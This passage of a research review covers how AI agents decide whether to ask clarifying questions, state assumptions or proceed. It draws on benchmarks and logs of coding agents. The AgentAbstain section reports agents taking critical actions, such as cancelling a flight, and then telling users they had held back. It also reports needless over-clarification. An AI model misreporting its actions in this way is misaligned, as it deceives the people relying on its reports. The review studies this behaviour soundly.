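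A frozen copy of the model calculates the gain. When Li, Wu and Meng had the model being trained score its own questions instead, answer quality fell to 0.61, and the model asked clarifying questions for only 23% of ambiguous requests. They think the reward drifts as the model changes. Yet Deng and colleagues' clarifier also scored its own questions, and its rewards rose steadily. The CIGAsk results come from single training runs, so it's hard to say how general this problem is.

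Other researchers have rewarded an image-generation assistant for recovering missing details, and coding agents for asking questions that users can answer.

### Simulated users are too easy to talk to

All these methods train models with simulated users that have an exact goal and answer every question. Real people may be less patient, less consistent or less sure of what they want, so a model could learn to ask questions that they can't answer or don't want to. Patience matters especially because simulated users never run out of it, so training penalises a fifth question only if the researchers add a penalty.

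*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulators behaved more alike than the people did. They gave more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and tended to rate the agent more generously. Testing with simulators can therefore make clarifying questions look less necessary than they are, because simulators volunteer details, but it can also make bad questions look less harmful, because simulators object less.

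Scores also depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the simulator shifted an agent's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks by up to 9 percentage points, more than twice the gain from Deng and colleagues' clarifier. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

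A gain can still be real if both systems face the same simulator, as they did in Deng and colleagues' tests, but it may not hold with a different user. STaR-GATE's 72% fell to 65% with one other simulator and peaked at 62% with another. The trained model still beat the original, so only part of its gain came from learning the quirks of one simulator.

Li, Wu and Meng tried different user simulators during training. Replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter model hardly changed CIGAsk's results. With a 3-billion-parameter simulator, answer quality fell from 0.80 to 0.68, and the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. In a small check, only one of the weaker simulator's eight replies matched its hidden intent. When asked which expense it meant, for instance, it named the wrong one. Confused people do this too, but a model trained with a confused user evidently learns to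 ask less because its questions rarely help.

Researchers have mostly responded by making simulated users volunteer less information. Deng and colleagues' simulator reveals a detail only when the question is specific and relevant, since otherwise the clarifier could earn its reward by asking "Can you tell me more?" CIGAsk's simulator responds to vague questions by asking for a more specific one, and gives only one detail at a time. These rules improve the questions, but they don't make the simulator imitate users who are impatient or unsure of what they want.

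Others build models to imitate users. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), these are more human-like than ordinary assistants told to act as users. The benchmark itself tests whether a simulated user follows its instructions about what to reveal and when, so a simulator can pass and still behave unlike a real user.

The most reliable check is to test the trained model with people. Of the five training methods described here, only CollabLLM has been tested this way, and its participants were paid to keep talking to the assistant.

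## Should an assistant ask, offer a menu, or state its assumption?

A model that has noticed a gap in a request still has to choose how to raise it. These are the main options for the manager who asked for "the quarterly report":

| Form | Example | What she has to do | What it can reveal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What do you need the report for?" | Think and type a reply | Needs the agent hadn't thought of | She replies "the usual", or doesn't know yet |
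| Yes-or-no question | "Is this for the board?" | Type one word | One detail | The agent needs several in a row, or asks about the wrong detail |
| Menu | Four buttons, one for each version of the report | Read four options and click | Which listed version she wants | The version she wants isn't listed |
| Sample drafts | Two opening pages, one explaining the bad quarter and one just presenting it | Read both pages | Preferences she can't put into words | The drafts differ in several ways, so her choice is hard to interpret |
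| Stated assumption | "I've used fiscal quarters and written this for the board." | Read one line, and reply if it's wrong | Nothing, unless she objects | She doesn't read it |
| Plan for approval | A list of the files to use, the sections to write and the people to email | Read the plan, then approve or edit it | Unwanted steps as well as misunderstandings | She approves it without reading it, or the plan omits the detail that matters |

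With a menu or a yes-or-no question, the user can choose the right answer only if the agent has included it. KnowNo's "an option not listed here" partly fixes this, but a user who picks it still has to explain what they want. Menus can also steer people towards the listed answers.

### Experiments that compare the forms

The best form of question depends on the task. In GATE's interviews, open questions worked best for predicting which articles people would read, while asking people to judge invented examples worked best for predicting which email addresses they would consider valid.

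An assistant can also switch between forms during a conversation. *Agentic Model Predictive Questioning Control in Visual Design* (2026) describes a method for this called A-MPQC, which plans several questions ahead to resolve the main ambiguities early. It also favours questions that the user is likely to answer rather than reject, which pushes it towards easy forms such as yes-or-no questions.

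On benchmarks for designing webpages and advertising banners, A-MPQC's designs were closer to what users wanted than those of systems that asked only multiple-choice or only open-ended questions. It also took less effort to use. Some of the gain may come from A-MPQC's planning ahead, so this is only moderate evidence for mixing the two types of question.

Sample drafts can discourage people from asking for changes if they look too finished. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, showed ten people AI-generated interfaces for tasks such as planning an event on a budget. The participants suggested 332 changes when the researchers asked for them, but often said that the polished look had kept them from considering any. One explained that plain boxes would have made him think "this is something I can change right now". Another couldn't imagine anything better after seeing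 the finished version. Some worried that asking for a small change would make the system redesign everything.

People were probably less dissatisfied than the 332 changes suggest, since the researchers had asked them to look for things to change. Still, the agent may learn more about what the manager wants from a rough outline of the quarterly report than from a beautifully formatted draft.

Kim and colleagues then built a system that could use questions, alternatives and rough sketches, and tested it with 12 people. Their responses depended more on the person than on the task. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an assistant should learn how each user likes to be asked, as well as what they want.

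### When a stated assumption beats a question

A stated assumption lets the agent carry on working, and the user needs to reply only if the guess is wrong. It works well if the guess is probably right, a mistake is easy to undo and the user will read the note. The expected loss, compared with knowing the answer from the start, is:

loss = (1 − p) · [r · k + (1 − r) · m]

Here p is the probability that the guess is right, and r is the probability that the user reads the note. If the guess is wrong, k is the time lost when she catches the mistake by reading the note, and m is the time lost when she doesn't.

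In the earlier example, the right report saved the manager 10 minutes and the wrong one wasted 20, so m is 30 minutes. Suppose a mistake she catches in the note takes 3 minutes to fix, and a question takes 2 minutes to answer.

| Situation | Guess is right | She reads the note | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 70% | 100% | 0.9 minutes | State the assumption |
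| Hurried reader | 70% | 50% | 5.0 minutes | Ask |
| Hurried reader, safer guess | 95% | 50% | 0.8 minutes | State the assumption |
| Agent emails the board before she reads the note | 70% | 100% | 9.0 minutes | Ask |

In the last row, the note comes too late to help, so k is also 30 minutes. If the guess has a 70% chance of being right and a wrong guess is easy to fix, the manager would have to read at least 86% of such notes for stating an assumption to do as well as asking a question.

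These figures leave out the time the agent spends waiting. If the manager is in a meeting, a question could hold up the report for an hour, while a note wouldn't delay it. But she is more likely to miss a note on page 12 than one at the top of the message, and a polished report may make her less inclined to object. If she doesn't reply, the agent can't tell whether she agreed or never saw the note, so it shouldn't treat her silence as proof that she always wants fiscal quarters.

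### What OpenAI tells its models to do

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. This is similar to the value-of-information rule, but without numbers. The assistant should first look for the missing detail in the conversation, in files or on the web, and ask only if it is still unsure.

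The default is to attempt the task and tell the user what information would improve the result. The exceptions are tasks that are too unclear and mistakes that would do too much harm, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse. If a question would be trivial, the assistant should state an assumption instead. These examples from the document show where OpenAI drew the line:

- **"What are some popular colleges in Rochester?"** The assistant should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and add that the user can say if they meant another Rochester. Asking which one they meant breaks the guideline.
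- **"Who's on the roster of the giants?"** The assistant should ask which of three sports teams the user means. If its memory shows that the user supports the San Francisco Giants, it should just give their roster.
- **"Help me write a Valentines day card to my husband".** The assistant should ask about the tone and any special memories, because a generic card wouldn't be much use.
- **A developer wants code translated from Python to JavaScript, with no other text in the output.** The assistant should write the code and mention in a comment that it is meant to run in Node.js, a common environment for JavaScript.

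The Rochester and Giants examples probably differ because New York is a fairly safe guess for Rochester, while "Giants" could easily mean any of the three teams. The Valentine's card is more debatable, since two short drafts, one funny and one romantic, might be easier to respond to than a list of questions.

OpenAI also said that the assistant should announce the steps a request requires and then carry on, but get confirmation before doing anything beyond the request. If an action is sensitive or irreversible, the user should be able to see what information the assistant will send and to whom.

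In one example, a user wants the assistant to analyse customer feedback with an outside service and post a summary on a public blog. The recommended reply is a four-step plan that includes removing identifying details and showing the user the draft before publishing it. The user hadn't mentioned privacy, but asking "Should I protect your customers' privacy?" would waste time because the answer is obvious. The plan lets the user check these precautions without having to answer that question.

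OpenAI published a revised version of the document on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is now organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. Using this context could make some questions unnecessary, as in the example of the San Francisco fan.

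Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the reorganised version similar to an older one in philosophy and practice. Under the new version, as he summarises it, a model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if possible, and seek clarification as needed. It should also check with users if it expects that they wouldn't endorse their own request on reflection. Covering every reading works for a question with two short answers, but the manager wouldn't want four complete quarterly reports.

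Models don't always behave as these documents prescribe. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An earlier audit, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), found that an OpenAI model followed the company's rules about 76% of the time, with an OpenAI model as the judge. That figure is an average over 46 rules, so it is weak evidence about clarifying questions. The rate is probably higher in ordinary use, because the auditors deliberately included prompts that had led to violations.

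### Deep research agents mostly don't notice the gap

When Wen and colleagues removed details from benchmark questions, they also recorded how the agents reacted. They tested DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two fairly small models trained for research, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Each agent could use its tools up to 15 times per question. The researchers didn't warn the agents that anything might be missing.

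GPT-5.4 mini sorted the responses into three groups, depending on whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and continued, or answered with no sign of having noticed the gap. Its labels agreed closely with the researchers' own on the 192 responses they had labelled themselves (Cohen's kappa was 0.92).

The table shows the results for the vaguest questions, from which the researchers had removed any scope, technical terms and preferences in the original. The first three columns are equally weighted averages over three benchmarks. The last column gives the range across benchmarks of the drop in quality, measured by how well the reports met the needs in the original question.

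| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice | Drop in report quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.7% | 25.5% | 73.8% | 36–63% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 14.5% | 18.0% | 67.4% | 26–65% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 13.2% | 85.6% | 40–60% |

The agents were even less likely to ask when less information was missing. When only the scope (such as a place or time period) was missing, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch never asked, and GPT-5.4 asked at most 1.7% of the time on any benchmark. Yet removing the scope significantly lowered report quality in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark.

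One original question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But some missing details made no difference. After "moderate-to-severe" was removed from a question about treating eczema with methotrexate, the report still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score. An agent that asked about every missing detail would have interrupted that user unnecessarily.

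Stating an assumption didn't prevent the loss of quality either. In three of the four types of shortened question, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than those where the agent hadn't noticed that information was missing. For example, one question was about how temperature affects the traps of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. When the researchers replaced its name with "a fungus", DR Tulu said it would cover two kinds of fungal structure, one of which had nothing to do with the original question. The report's score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

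This is weak evidence that stating assumptions makes reports worse, because the reports that stated them may have been worse anyway. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook a gap when the intended meaning is easy to guess, and state an assumption when they are less sure. A fairer test would have agents answer the same questions with and without stating their assumptions.

The study also scored each report as the agent first delivered it. A real user could have read the note about fungi and corrected the agent, and allowing such corrections is the main reason to write a note. No one answered the agents' clarifying questions either, so the results don't show how much asking would have helped. The study left out commercial deep research products because the researchers couldn't inspect their searches, and those products may ask more often.

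Wen and colleagues point out that someone who discovers a misunderstanding only after reading a long report has to work out what was missing, rephrase the request and wait for another search. An agent could avoid much of this by stating its assumptions before it starts searching, so that the user can correct them first.

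## Do agents ask at the right time during long tasks?

An agent may be able to find missing information in the user's files, so the start of a task isn't always the best time to ask for it. But the longer the agent waits, the more of its work may depend on a wrong guess. If the manager's agent learns only at step 35 that it chose the wrong quarters, it has to redo much of the report, and by then she may have left her desk.

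Long tasks also leave users with few natural moments to correct the agent. In the logs *TraceDance* (2026) analysed, sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 52.4 tool calls (such as reading or editing a file) but only 5.8 user messages, or about nine tool calls per message.

### Making complete tasks incomplete

To test whether agents ask when they should, researchers need requests with known gaps. LHAW, the benchmark by Pu and colleagues, makes them in three stages:

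1. A language model picks out the separate details in a complete request. It scores each one from 0 to 1 for how much harm a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could work it out (guessability). The details with the highest criticality × (1 − guessability) come first.
2. The model removes one or two of these details.
3. Agents attempt the incomplete request several times, and the researchers sort it by what happens.

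An output file name that appears only in the request scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The third stage is necessary because a gap in the instructions may not affect the result. One original task told the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version omits that instruction but still asks for a column called "Total Earnings", so a capable agent could probably guess what to do. Pu and colleagues call a gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed but the results vary, and benign if the agent fills the gap correctly every time. They discard shortened requests that have become a different valid task, such as "find all users aged 18 to 34" with the age range removed.

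The finished benchmark has 285 requests, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. They come from MCP-Atlas (using outside software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real code). The table shows the share of MCP-Atlas tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts, averaged over five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro.

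| Type of gap | Complete request | Incomplete, can't ask | Incomplete, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 97% | 94% | 94% |

The differences in the third column are partly circular because the researchers sorted the gaps by whether agents failed. The last column is more informative. Being able to ask recovered about three-fifths of the loss when the gap was outcome-critical but made no difference on average when the gap was benign. The recovery was smaller on the other benchmarks. Across all three types of gap, asking raised average success from 30% to 37% in the office tasks and from 73% to 79% in the coding tasks.

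How often a model asked depended heavily on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its runs on MCP-Atlas but only 11% on the coding tasks, where being able to ask didn't raise its success rate. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its coding runs, and being able to ask raised its success rate from 69% to 91%.

Vague wording was harder to handle than missing details. When Pu and colleagues replaced details with phrases such as "the file", Gemini 3 Flash completed 19% of the office tasks, compared with 30% when they deleted the details. They suggest that models tend to guess confidently at what a vague phrase means, whereas a missing detail is easier to notice.

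They also tested whether an agent takes the user's availability into account. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The busy user still got about two-thirds as much improvement from fewer than half as many questions, so the model evidently dropped many of its less useful ones.

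### Noticing a gap, asking about it and using the answer

An agent can fail to notice that information is missing, ask a poor question, or ignore a good answer. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested for these failures separately on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They used GPT-4o to shorten each problem description, removing details such as error messages and code, and to simulate a user who had the full description and knew which files needed changing.

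For the first skill, agents received either the full or the shortened description and could choose whether to ask. Some prompts said only that agents could ask if anything was unclear, while others said that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Missed gaps, mild prompt | Needless questions, mild prompt | Missed gaps, strong prompt | Needless questions, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
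| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The strong prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the descriptions apart, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything. DeepSeek asked less when told that asking was critical, and Qwen never asked. These results may slightly underrate careful agents, because the test counted only questions in the first three turns. An agent that read the code for longer before asking would count as having missed the gap.

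Reading the code first seemed to lead to better questions. When the researchers required every model to ask, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked about what they couldn't find there. Qwen and DeepSeek asked immediately, including about details that were in the code. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per problem and Qwen roughly six, yet they obtained similar amounts of information. DeepSeek's questions were often so technical that the user couldn't answer them.

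An agent can look up some details itself, such as the location of a file. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems where it asked which files to change and 38% of the others. The gap was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4, at 47% and 44%, probably because it was better at finding the files itself. Qwen did worse when it asked, solving 40% compared with 48%. It often got the locations from the user and then searched for the same files anyway. The models chose when to ask, so the problems in each group may have differed in other ways.

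Letting models ask questions raised their success rates by up to 74% in relative terms, but no model did as well as it had with the full description. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80% of its full-description success rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 only 61%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two-agent system in *Ask or Assume?* recovered nearly all of the success lost without the full description, so later models may use answers better.

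### How quickly an answer loses its value

In those tests the agent chose when to ask, so a late question might reflect a harder problem. Gulati and colleagues separated timing from the agent's judgement by turning off its ability to ask and supplying the missing detail themselves. They used 84 incomplete requests from LHAW and followed the same procedure for each request and model:

1. Run the complete request three times and calculate the average number of actions.
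2. Start the incomplete request and let the agent work for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number.
3. Insert a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."
4. Let the agent finish, then check the result.

They also ran each request with the detail included from the start and with the detail never supplied. They made three attempts under each condition, for a total of 6,048 runs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted tasks from all three benchmarks, while DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

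Gulati and colleagues expected an answer to lose value as the agent did more work that depended on it:

V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t))

V(t) is the value of the answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. The goal affects almost every action, while an input such as a file's location affects only the steps that use the file, so a missing goal should become urgent sooner. Taken literally, the formula is too strict because it assumes that nobody can undo an action. If an agent's first two actions both depend on a wrong goal, C is already 1 and the correct goal is worthless under the formula, even though the agent could start again.

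The effect of timing was clearest on MCP-Atlas. A score of 0.78 means that the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts for 78% of task-model pairs.

| Missing detail | Cases | In the request | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input | 28 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
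| Constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Context | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Supplying the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as including it in the request. Most of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file but had asked only for a format suitable for spreadsheets, and the models chose JSON. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

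Gulati and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that supplying a missing input helps until about halfway through a task. Agents succeeded in 13 of the 28 cases when the input arrived 10% of the way through, and in 10 when it arrived at 30% or 50%. Without it, they would have succeeded in about nine. So after the first few actions, the input added roughly one success. The constraint tasks can't be used to judge timing, because agents nearly always failed them even with the complete request.

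The office tasks were also too hard to reveal much. Agents completed only 20% of those with a missing goal even when the request included it, and the time at which they received it made no consistent difference. The coding tasks were easier, and the results looked quite different:

| Missing detail | Cases | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 21 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
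| Input | 24 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | 31 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The paper's results mostly don't support the claim in its abstract that supplying any type of detail after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. A late answer was clearly harmful only for inputs on MCP-Atlas, where success was 0.25 when the answer came 90% of the way through the task and 0.33 without it, a difference of about two cases. In the coding tasks, answers about goals, inputs and constraints helped even at 90%. This may be because agents can revise code they have already written, or because a few coding tasks needed only one action, so all five answer times were the same.

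Late answers still waste work. In the office tasks, the share of actions taken before the answer that didn't appear in the complete-request runs rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. In the coding tasks, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on waste, because an agent may learn something useful while exploring.

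Gulati and colleagues also found that different models tended to succeed on the same tasks under the same conditions, especially in the office tasks. They take this as evidence that the best time to answer depends mainly on the task. But models would also agree if some tasks were harder for all of them, so the agreement is weak evidence about timing. The samples are small throughout, and the 19 of 84 requests with benign gaps probably made answers look less valuable at every point.

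The safest conclusion is that an agent should clarify the goal within its first action or two. It can reasonably spend a few actions looking for inputs before it asks for them.

### When agents choose the moment themselves

In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each 100 times on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average and Claude's came at 50%. One of GPT-5.2's questions was whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal year or of the calendar year.

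GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, which the paper describes as too much. That rate isn't necessarily too high, because every task lacked some information. GPT-5.2 did complete fewer tasks than Claude (3% compared with 11%), but the two models differ in many other ways.

The instructions also warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to use the question tool to get it. Even so, they asked less often than in LHAW's own tests on tasks from the same benchmark, where GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. These rates evidently depend a lot on the tasks and the set-up, so they are a poor guide to how often a model asks in general.

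Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of the models asks at the best time. That is plausible for missing goals, since 43% is well past the point where answers about goals lost most of their value on MCP-Atlas. But the models chose when to ask in the office tasks, where timing had made little measurable difference.

### Acting first and objecting afterwards

If every task were missing information, a model that asked in every session would look perfect. Some benchmarks therefore include requests that need no question. HiL-Bench penalises unnecessary questions, and half of the paired tasks in AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues, are ones the agent should simply complete. AgentAbstain also covers newer models than the timing study. The table shows how often each model handled both tasks in a pair correctly, for the two problem types closest to an underspecified request.

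| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 when a detail was missing but not when an action was ambiguous. Each type has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a five-point gap is a difference of one or two tasks. The benchmark also doesn't measure how early an agent asks or refuses.

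It does detect agents that object too late. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of runs on tasks where the agent should have stopped, it took the critical action and then told the user that it had held back. On tasks that involved changing something, the rate was about 10% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for GPT-5.2.

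Agents should be more willing to stop before an action that is hard to reverse, but the models in this test weren't. They held back correctly 59% of the time when the task involved changing something and 62% when it only required a report. Investigating before starting didn't always help either. Some problems became visible only during the work, and in 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after the evidence had appeared in a tool's output.

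### How often deployed coding agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging because complex tasks probably leave more unspecified. But Anthropic notes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

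These were the most common reasons for stopping, as classified by Claude itself:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Roughly half of the stops were about what the user wanted, if we count choices between approaches. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). An earlier question from Claude might have prevented some of these interruptions.

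*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, about 69% of them with Claude Code. Users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. It asked in only about 3% of turns (a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message), while users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts.

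The two studies cover different people. Baumann and colleagues studied open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging software. They may also have counted only questions asked through Claude Code's dedicated question tool, which their example of a clarification uses, and missed those Claude typed as ordinary text. Anthropic had a much larger sample but was studying its own product. It is hard to say which figure is closer to typical use, and neither shows how many of the questions were needed.

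Most users are probably still at their desks when an agent asks a question. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in the data from Baumann and colleagues and 45 seconds in Anthropic's. Only about one turn in a thousand ran for 45 minutes or more, but a wrong assumption can waste the most work in those turns.

The logs also suggest that a good time for an agent to check with the user is after it has planned its work and before it starts. Claude Code has a planning mode, in which it writes a plan before it changes any code. Calls to leave that mode made up 0.1% of the agents' tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted. Many users evidently read the plan, saw something they didn't want and stopped the agent before it had changed anything.

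## How often do assistants ask too much?

A coding agent that stops to ask in only 3% of its turns could still be asking too much if most of those questions are needless. Over-clarification takes at least five forms, and researchers need a different check for each:

| Kind of needless question | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The user has already said | "Who is the report for?" after she has mentioned the board | Search the conversation |
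| The agent could look it up | "When does your fiscal year start?" when the last report gives the date | See whether the agent can find the answer in the files |
| The user can't know | "In what order does the ledger software process refunds?" | Compare the question with what users know |
| The answer changes nothing | "Fiscal or calendar quarters?" when they are identical | Do the task with each answer and compare the results |
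| One question too many | "What tone would you like?" after she has said "just write it" | Stop one question earlier and see whether the result is worse |

Asking the user for the final answer is an extreme case of asking for something she can't know. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, includes a prompt that tells models not to ask for it.

Some questions are sensible when the agent asks them but turn out to be needless. If the manager doesn't mind whether the report covers staffing, asking her about it wastes her time, even though the agent couldn't have known that beforehand.

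### Too many questions or too few?

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, counted repeated and irrelevant questions in conversations between GPT-5.4 and a simulated user. Every request was ambiguous but had one intended meaning. The researchers either gave the model no instructions about ambiguity or told it to ask for clarification when it detected any. The counts are averages per conversation.

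| Task | Told to ask? | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | No | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 63% |
| Trivia | Yes | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 60% |
| Database queries | No | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 66% |
| Database queries | Yes | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 62% |
| Charts | No | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 69% |
| Charts | Yes | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 70% |

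Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 asked almost no questions, needless or otherwise. With it, the model made fewer wrong assumptions but averaged roughly one repeated and one irrelevant question per conversation. The true number of irrelevant ones is probably higher, because the formula counts each early one as less than a full question. The final answers did not improve overall, probably because the simulated user corrected every wrong assumption anyway. Li and colleagues, who developed CIGAsk, likewise found that prompted models either asked questions about every request or asked questions too vague to help.

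Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *ClarifyMT-Bench* that models ask too little. They collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Can you plan a 3-day trip for me?", and had language models write replies as six types of user. One type gives precise details and another refuses to give any ("Anything is fine"). The other four are vague, off-topic, self-contradictory or factually wrong. At each turn, ten models chose whether to answer or ask. The correct choice was to ask about the original request, answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after any other reply.

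Averaged over the ten models, the published scores give these error rates:

| Situation | Correct choice | Models chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Ask | 23% |
| After a precise reply | Answer | 34% |
| After a refusal | Answer | 56% |
| After any other reply | Ask | 22% |

When the models should have answered, they often asked another question instead. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this for users who refuse. Their conclusion rests partly on accuracy falling as conversations get longer. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, falls from 78% on the first turn to 57% on the second. But for all ten models, the second-turn figure almost exactly equals the first-turn accuracy multiplied by the accuracy on the second decision alone. The second-turn figure therefore seems to count a conversation as correct only if the model got both turns right, so it would fall even if the model were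 equally good at every turn.

The averages also combine models with opposite habits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after 63% of precise replies but answered too early after only 6% of the unhelpful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 3% and 55%.

### How both findings can be right

The prompt greatly affects how often models ask questions. Luo and colleagues required every reply to begin with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is", so their prompt presented asking as an option. Dutta and colleagues' default prompt didn't mention asking.

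How often models ask too much also depends on the choice of tasks. Every request in *ClarifyMT-Bench* was ambiguous, so answering was never correct on the first turn. Answering was correct in only a third of cases on the second turn, so models had many more chances to ask too little than too much.

Researchers also disagree about when a question is needed. Many benchmarks treat every ambiguous request as a reason to ask, but *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people usually don't ask when wording is ambiguous. In most of those cases, people seemed to use the ambiguity deliberately to keep the conversation efficient.

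An agent can also make both errors in the same task. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the runs where agents asked a question. It found over-clarification in 38% of these runs for GPT-5.2 and under-clarification in 21%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 8% and 31%. Leaving out the runs without questions probably makes under-clarification look rarer than it is.

One reason may be that models look for the wrong kinds of ambiguity. According to *Knowing but Not Showing*, models are more likely than people to see ambiguity about identity and much less likely to see ambiguity about scope. Such a model could ask which company the manager means but not which months the report should cover.

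### HiL-Bench penalises both errors

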